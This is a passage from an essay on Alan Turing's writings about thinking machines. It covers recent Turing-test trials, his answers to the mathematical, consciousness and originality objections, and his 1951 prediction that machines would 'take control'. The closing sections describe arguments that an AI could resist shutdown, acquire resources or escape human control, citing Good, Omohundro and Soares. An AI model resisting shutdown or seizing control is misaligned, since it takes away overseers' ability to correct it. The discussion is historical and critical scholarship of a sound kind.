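With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real people significantly more than half the time in both groups. LLaMa did so only with the Prolific group, and its result with students did not differ significantly from guessing.

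Turing's 1950 forecast has therefore come true, about 25 years late. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met his 30 per cent mark overall even without the persona. The mark was low, since ELIZA nearly reached it with the Prolific group. His estimate of storage was far too small for machines of this kind. LLaMa's 405 billion weights, at sixteen binary digits each, take up about 6,500 times the space he allowed.

Passing the test differs from meeting the forecast. Jones and Bergen compared the machines with chance (50 per cent), whereas Turing had proposed comparing them with a man pretending to be a woman. Unlike Copeland, they think the three-person game is harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a human. In earlier three-person trials, interrogators identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

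Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes with 205 people, using LLaMa and the newer GPT-5. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the models that passed also did so in the longer games.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success without adding to its knowledge or its ability to reason, so passing depends heavily on manner. Turing's rules allow a persona, because he expected people to program the machine for the game. But most interrogators did not ask the sort of questions he had in mind. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. To explain their verdicts, they most often cited style, such as a typing error. Bergen now thinks the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" instead of intelligence.

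A machine can also pass even if its text differs from a person's. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games to automatic judges. The human interrogators had been right in 54.6 per cent of these games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in wording, was right in 89.4 per cent. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9 per cent, but only 59 per cent when the machine had a persona. GPTZero remained accurate when the machine had a persona but did little better than guessing on ELIZA, which Claude recognised every time.

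Zhao and colleagues reached a similar result with single written answers to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding. Their 3,824 human participants found GPT-5 harder to recognise than GPT-4, though they still did better than chance. A simple statistical model picked out GPT-5's answers 92.5 per cent of the time using signs that people mostly missed, such as length, typing errors and punctuation.

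Other trials in 2026 had mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 passed in Finnish, but the trial had only 36 participants. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people correctly told machines from humans 72 per cent of the time, slightly above Turing's limit. The machines wrote messages more than three times as long as people's, which may have helped to expose them. Passing in speech is harder still. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took the best talking system for a person 38 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for real English speakers. Turing excluded voices from the game, so this result doesn't count against a pass on his terms. The evidence supports the claim that a well-prompted model can hold a short typed conversation that most people can't tell from a person's.

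### The mathematical objection

Turing answered nine objections in the 1950 paper. The three that have mattered most since are the mathematical objection, the argument from consciousness, and Lovelace's claim that machines originate nothing. The other six are the theological objection, the "heads in the sand" objection, a list of things machines supposedly can't do, the continuity of the nervous system, the informality of human behaviour, and extra-sensory perception.

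The mathematical objection runs as follows:

1. For any machine that answers yes-or-no questions, there is some question that it answers wrongly or never answers.
2. Human mathematicians have no such limit.
3. So the human mind can do something that no machine can.

Turing himself had proved a form of the premise about machines, using the same kind of argument as in his article on puzzles. If someone asks a machine M whether another machine, D, will ever answer "yes", and D works out M's reply and then does the opposite, M can avoid a mistake only by giving no answer.

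Turing rejected the premise about people, which he said its supporters had stated "without any sort of proof". People often give wrong answers too. And someone who finds a question that one machine gets wrong has outdone only that machine, since another may answer it correctly.

His other reply goes back to the 1947 lecture: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." The theorems restrict machines that must never be wrong, so they don't limit how much intelligence a machine can show if it is allowed to make mistakes, as mathematicians are when they try out new methods.

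Turing illustrated this in 1948 with a story about the mathematician Gauss. As a schoolboy, Gauss was asked to add 15 + 18 + 21 + ... + 54 and at once wrote down 483. He had presumably noticed that the numbers rise in equal steps, so the 14 terms have an average of 34½. Turing then imagined a teacher who sets several sums of this kind, followed by 23 + 34 + 45 + ... + 100 + 112 + 122 + ... + 199. These numbers go up by 11 each time, except that the ninth is 112 instead of 111. If Gauss missed this and used his short cut, he would get 1,887 instead of 1,888. The quickness that made him clever could thus lead him into a mistake that less intelligent children, adding the numbers one by one, would probably avoid.

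The philosopher John Lucas revived the objection in 1961, and the mathematician Roger Penrose later defended a version of it. For any machine that proves statements of arithmetic and never contradicts itself, Gödel's method produces a statement that the machine can't prove but we can see is true. Lucas concluded that no such machine is equivalent to a mind. Turing's answer still applies. We can see that the statement is true only if we know that the machine never contradicts itself, and we don't know this about a machine as complicated as a mind, or about our own minds.

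*The Legacy of Alan Turing, Volumes 1 and 2*, a review of the essay collection of that name, finds another gap in the argument. Even if the mind isn't equivalent to a universal machine, it might be another kind of machine. Turing described one in his doctoral thesis, an imaginary "O-machine" that performs at least one operation no universal machine can. Penrose accepts that the argument can be extended to machines well beyond ordinary computers. But the extended argument would count against almost any scientific account of the mind, which makes an error in it seem more likely.

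In the 1952 discussion, Newman suggested that machines would have begun to think when one could solve a mathematical problem for which there is no systematic method. Today's systems appear to meet that standard. In "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (September 2026), Terence Tao and other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can now solve major mathematical problems, though they said that the real goal is understanding. This suggests that the limit Lucas described has little effect on the problems mathematicians care about, though it doesn't refute his argument, which uses a statement tailored to each machine.

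### Consciousness

In a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949, Geoffrey Jefferson argued that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet or a concerto from its own thoughts and feelings, and not "by the chance fall of symbols". The machine must also know that it has written the work. Jefferson assumed that real thinking requires feeling, and that a machine could show signs of feeling without having any. If both assumptions are right, no amount of good conversation can show that a machine thinks.

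Turing replied that Jefferson's objection, taken to its extreme, makes it impossible to know that anyone else thinks. To be sure that a machine or another person thinks, one would have to be that machine or person. This is solipsism, the view that one can be certain only of one's own mind. People avoid arguing about it endlessly by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing expected Jefferson to extend the convention to a machine that talked well enough.

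Turing imagined an oral examination on a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. He doubted that Jefferson would call such answers "an easy contrivance" if a machine could keep them up.

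An examination like this is good evidence that the witness understands the poem, but much weaker evidence that it feels anything. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify a machine, which they suggest is because models learn from so much text on the subject. Jefferson could also reject the game without accepting solipsism. We have reason to believe that other people feel because their bodies and brains are like ours, as well as because of what they say, whereas with a computer we have only the words. Turing did not answer this point. He admitted that consciousness is somewhat mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before deciding how well a machine could play.

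### Originality

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer, in the nineteenth century but never finished it. Ada Lovelace wrote in a memoir on the machine that it had no claim to originality and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". On this view, the machine only does what it is told, so anything new in its results belongs to whoever gave the orders.

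Turing thought Lovelace's statement was reasonable given the evidence she had, but that it did not rule out machines capable of originality. Babbage's Analytical Engine was universal, so if any digital machine can think for itself, the engine could have imitated it with enough memory and speed.

Some people rephrase the objection as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," and said this was usually because he had calculated carelessly what they would do. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. In reply to another objection, about the informality of human behaviour, he described a program he had written for the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another.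 He defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would answer a new number. His point was that a machine can follow fixed laws that nobody could discover by watching it.

A machine's ability to surprise us is weak evidence by itself that it thinks, because a broken machine can surprise us too. Turing also expected critics to credit his surprise to a creative act of his own rather than to the machine. He thought this objection led back to the argument from consciousness.

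The comparison with a teacher in his 1948 report is more convincing. Giving a machine's creator credit for its intelligence is like giving a teacher credit for a pupil's discoveries. The teacher may be pleased with their teaching methods, and may have expected results of that kind, but can't claim a result they didn't tell the pupil. The comparison is strongest for machines that learn, whose teachers often don't know what is going on inside them. Turing also asked in 1950 how anyone could be sure their own original work hadn't grown from something they were taught.

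Turing did not claim to have shown that machines could be very creative. He compared most minds to an atomic pile below critical size, where the disturbance caused by an incoming neutron dies away. An idea presented to such a mind produces, on average, less than one new idea. In a few minds, one idea sets off a whole theory, as a neutron can set off a growing reaction in a larger pile. Turing asked whether a machine could work like these few minds. He offered the comparison only as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

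## Machines that surpass people and take control

A machine that can originate ideas might eventually surpass the people who built it. Turing discussed this possibility several times between 1947 and 1951, but the texts in *Mechanical Intelligence* deal mainly with why people dislike the idea. The 1951 talks, which the volume leaves out, are the only places where he said what might happen.

### Masters, rivals and souls

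In the 1947 lecture, Turing divided the people who would work with the ACE into masters and servants. The masters would write its instruction tables, while the servants would feed it punched cards, collect its data and repair it, in effect acting as its limbs. He expected the machine to take over both kinds of work. Engineers could replace the servants with mechanical limbs and sense organs, such as a device that reads values from a curve. The masters could be replaced too, because once a technique becomes routine, someone can write instruction tables that let the computer do it alone.

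In 1947, Turing thought the masters might refuse to let this happen. To protect their jobs, they could surround their work with mystery and meet any dangerous suggestion with excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish". He called such a reaction from these experts "a very real danger".

The 1948 report opens with five reasons why people assume that machines can't be intelligent. One is an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have "any rivals in intellectual power". Turing thought intellectuals felt this as much as anyone, since "they have more to lose". He wrote that even people who accept the possibility find it very disagreeable. He compared it with the possibility that another animal species might supersede us, which nobody can rule out. Another reason is the religious belief that building such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence", after Prometheus, who stole fire from the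 gods in Greek myth.

Turing called both objections purely emotional and saw no need to refute them. He doubted that arguments would change anyone's mind, though actual machines might. Still, he thought the objections couldn't be ignored entirely, because the idea of intelligence is itself "emotional rather than mathematical".

Both objections appear again in the 1950 paper. The theological objection is that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to animals or machines. Turing replied in theological terms that this limits God's power, since God could surely give a soul to an elephant, presumably along with a brain good enough to use it. He argued the same for machines. People who build thinking machines would no more usurp God's power than parents do, and would only be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". Turing then set this reply aside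 as speculation. Theological arguments did not impress him, and he recalled that in Galileo's time people had quoted the Bible to argue that the earth doesn't move.

The "heads in the sand" objection is that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe they are impossible. Turing thought most people who think about the matter feel something like this. He wrote that we like to believe we are superior to the rest of creation, and preferably that we must be, because then we can't lose our "commanding position". He expected the feeling to be strong in intellectuals, who value thinking most. He wrote that the argument was too weak to need refuting and that consolation would be more appropriate, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

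Turing was right that fear of the consequences is a bad argument against the possibility of thinking machines, since something can be both dreadful and possible. But he did not say whether the consequences would be dreadful, and nothing else in the volume answers that question. The 1950 paper ends with the hope that machines will eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields".

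### The May 1951 broadcast

*Can Digital Computers Think?* was the third of five talks on computers on the BBC's Third Programme, a station for serious music, literature and ideas. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, cites an estimate of about 90,000 listeners for a 1949 broadcast on that station. Listeners to the series were repeatedly assured that the new machines were not going to be "electronic brains", but Turing argued that one could reasonably call a digital computer a brain.

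Turing started from the idea that a digital computer is a universal machine, able to do the work of any other calculating machine. If the brain is a calculating machine, he argued, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

Turing listed the assumptions behind this argument. The brain's behaviour must be predictable by calculation, at least in principle, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied because of quantum indeterminacy. The computer must also have enough speed and storage, and Turing thought this probably meant a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. Finally, someone must write the program, which nobody yet knew how to do. Turing compared the task to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island without enough paper.

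Brains also seem to have free will, whereas a program completely determines what a computer does. Turing left open whether free will is an illusion, because a machine that imitates a brain only has to appear to have it. A roulette wheel or some radium could supply random choices, but neither is strictly necessary, since a machine can seem random to anyone who doesn't know how it works.

Near the end, Turing turned from the rational arguments to what he called the irrational ones. He said that many people oppose the idea of a thinking machine because they don't like it, and that he could see why. A machine that could think "might think more intelligently than we do", and he asked where that would leave us. He said we could perhaps keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but we would still feel greatly humbled as a species.

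Turing added that the pig or the rat might also supersede us. He said we don't worry about this because we have lived with them for so long and they haven't become much cleverer. The danger from machines was "much closer". If it came at all, it would almost certainly come "within the next millennium", which he gave as an outer limit rather than his best guess. He considered the danger remote but still a possible cause of anxiety.

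Turing said that speakers on this subject usually offered their listeners some comfort, such as the claim that no machine could ever write good English or smoke a pipe. He refused to, because he didn't believe such limits exist. He hoped nobody would put much effort into giving machines human bodies, which he thought would be as unpleasant as artificial flowers. But he did want people to try to build a thinking machine, because he thought it would help us find out how we ourselves think.

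Martin Armstrong, the talk's only known reviewer, wrote in the BBC's weekly *The Listener* that he disliked the idea of thinking machines only because he thought it misused the word "think".

### The "Heretical Theory"

According to Copeland, Turing gave his other talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme produced in Manchester. The heresy in the title is his denial of the common saying that "You cannot make a machine to think for you". He claimed that people could build machines that imitate the human mind very closely. Such machines would make mistakes and sometimes say new and interesting things.

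Most of the talk is about how to educate such a machine. Turing pointed out that a teacher could cheat by choosing experiences that automatically build up a structure planned in advance. He thought this almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine, though he had done something close to it in his own P-type experiment. To prevent such cheating, he proposed a schoolmaster who is not allowed to know in detail how the machine works. A mechanic would keep the machine running. If he suspected a fault, he could return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there, but he could not teach the machine himself.

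The machine would communicate by typewriter and spend most of its time on games such as chess, Go and perhaps bridge. Its memory would list in order everything it had said, heard and played. It would also have "indexes of experiences", such as an index of the words used and when, or of the patterns that had occurred on parts of a Go board. When the machine had to choose, it would look up features of the present situation, find what it had done in similar situations, and check how well that had turned out. If the records conflicted, it could at first take a vote among them, and later it might work out a better rule for itself. It could also begin to record parts of its internal state, and so remember its thoughts.

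The schoolmaster would still have keys for giving the machine pleasure and pain. The machine would learn to seek things that had often accompanied pleasure and avoid those that had often accompanied pain, so the schoolmaster might be able to use a few angry words instead of the pain key.

Turing also wanted each machine to have a tape of random 0s and 1s to use when making choices. An experimenter could then control a machine's development to some extent by fixing, say, ten of these digits. Ten binary digits have 1,024 possible combinations, so about one machine in 1,024 would get the same ten by chance and might develop just as far.

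At the end of the talk, Turing asked his listeners to assume that such machines are possible. Religious people might oppose them, as they had opposed Galileo, and intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs would oppose them too. Turing thought these intellectuals were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in keeping up with the machines. He said that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

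In Butler's 1872 novel, a scholar in an imaginary country argues that machines are evolving much faster than living things, and that people who depend on machines and keep improving them will gradually become their servants. His readers are so alarmed that they destroy most of their machines.

The "take control" sentence is not in Turing's much better-known 1950 paper, though writers often credit it to that paper. The 1950 paper does list Butler's chapters on machines in its bibliography. A commentary from APC on Stuart Russell's lectures gives the right year for the sentence but changes its meaning by misquoting "we should have to expect" as "we should expect". In the British English of Turing's day, "we should have to" meant "we would have to", so Turing was describing what would follow if thinking machines were possible, not telling anyone what to expect.

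Printed texts of the talk also differ. In *The Essential Turing*, the intellectuals will be busy "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say", a phrase apparently missing from a 1996 printing. Someone added it by hand to the typist's copy, with a note that it came from Turing's own typescript. The phrase makes the intellectuals' position look worse, because they already find the machines hard to follow.

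### The argument for a takeover

Turing's reasoning has three premises:

1. People can build machines that think about as well as they do.
2. Such machines would soon become much more intelligent than people.
3. If machines are much more intelligent than people, they will end up in control.

Turing put nearly all his effort into arguing that thinking machines can be built. His argument from universality and his work on how to teach machines both support this claim.

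Turing gave only two reasons for the claim that machines would soon surpass us. A machine that doesn't die keeps what it has learnt, and machines that talk to one another can share it. These reasons make steady progress plausible but don't show that it would be fast. People also pass on what they know, through books and schools, without becoming much more intelligent.

I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, gave a stronger reason in 1965. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of research on the dangers of AI, quotes his argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could then do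 the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but whether it does depends on how hard each improvement is. If every step makes the next one much harder, the gains shrink and the process dies away, like the reaction in an atomic pile below critical size.

Turing gave almost no support for the premise about control, although his conclusion depends on it. His comparison of the machines to pigs and rats suggests that people are in charge because they are the cleverest species. But a clever machine also needs some means of acting on the world, and the machine in the "Heretical Theory" has only a typewriter. In the May talk, Turing imagined machines that think better than we do but remain subservient because we can switch them off. He did not say whether this would keep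 working. Butler's story suggests one way it could fail, since people who depend on their machines can't turn them off without harming themselves.

Turing also didn't explain what goals the machines would have. The machine in the "Heretical Theory" learns to seek whatever has been associated with its schoolmaster's approval, which seems more likely to make it obedient than ambitious. Burden and colleagues describe a later argument by Steve Omohundro that a machine with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and to preserve itself, since it can't achieve the goal if it no longer exists. On this view, a machine could resist being switched off without wanting to rule.

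Nate Soares and others found that rewarding a machine for accepting shutdown doesn't easily solve the problem. The machine resists if the reward is too small, and has a reason to make people switch it off if the reward is too large. A machine that is indifferent to being shut down has a reason to take large risks. These arguments assume that the machine always tries to get as much as possible of whatever it values. Burden and colleagues note that people don't obviously behave like that, and that intelligent machines might not either.

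Good was less certain than Turing that people would lose control. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

### Warning, mockery or satire

People doubted how serious Turing was even before the 1951 talks. In 1949 he told *The Times* that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. The *British Medical Journal* commented that he probably did not mean this "to be taken too seriously".

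The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes Turing's prediction seriously. At a summit in Delhi in 2026, he quoted Turing's "take control" sentence and said that we still have no answer to Turing's question, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. NDTV's version of the quotation leaves out Turing's reasons for expecting a takeover, which are that machines don't die and that they learn from one another. In the summary of his talk *How Not to Destroy the World with AI*, Russell says that Turing was right to be concerned but "wrong to think that doom is inevitable". Turing predicted a loss of control but did not say that it would be a disaster, so Russell's mention of doom goes beyond the text.

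*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) calls the passage in the May talk a warning. Its quotation goes straight from our feeling humbled to the "new danger", leaving out Turing's comparison with the pig and the rat and his timescale of a millennium. The full passage is funnier and less urgent. Still, Turing called the prospect a danger, said it could cause anxiety, and refused to reassure his listeners.

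Copeland describes the visions of the future in both talks as hackneyed and "comic-strip stuff", but he adds that they reveal Turing's profound grasp of what computers could become, at a time when the only ones in existence were tiny. He is judging how the predictions look now, and doesn't claim that Turing was joking.

Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, finds "gentle mockery" of people who fear machines, though with "a serious edge". Turing's jokes support this, especially his advice to seek consolation in the transmigration of souls. Proudfoot treats the remark about the pig and the rat as a dry put-down, but Turing used it to make a contrast. He said we can ignore the animals because they aren't getting cleverer, whereas the danger from machines is much closer. Proudfoot also joins the phrase about the next millennium to the "take control" sentence, as if Turing had dated the takeover.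 The two come from different talks, and Turing gave no such date.

Bernardo Gonçalves argued in 2023 that Turing was satirizing intellectuals who guard their power. On this reading, Turing hoped that machines would take over their work, turn them into ordinary people and spread power more evenly.

Turing certainly targeted intellectuals in 1948, in 1950 and in the "Heretical Theory", and the masters in his 1947 lecture are people of the same kind. He also had a reason to mock them. In November 1946, three months before the lecture, his director, Charles Darwin, had written to *The Times* that the new machines would "in no way replace thought".

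The hope for a fairer society is much harder to find in the texts. Turing told the intellectuals that they would probably keep their jobs, and a takeover by machines would not obviously spread power among people. Gonçalves points out that Turing expected individuals, not governments or companies, to educate the machines, but Turing never said that this would change who has power. In the May talk, he did not mention intellectuals and described the whole species being humbled.

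Turing laughed at intellectuals who feared for their jobs, but he was probably serious when he predicted that machines would one day surpass everyone. He had already made the same comparison with another species in his 1948 report, which he wrote for his employer rather than for a radio audience. The prediction is a strange warning, though, because the only precaution he suggested was switching off the power, and he still wanted people to build the machines.
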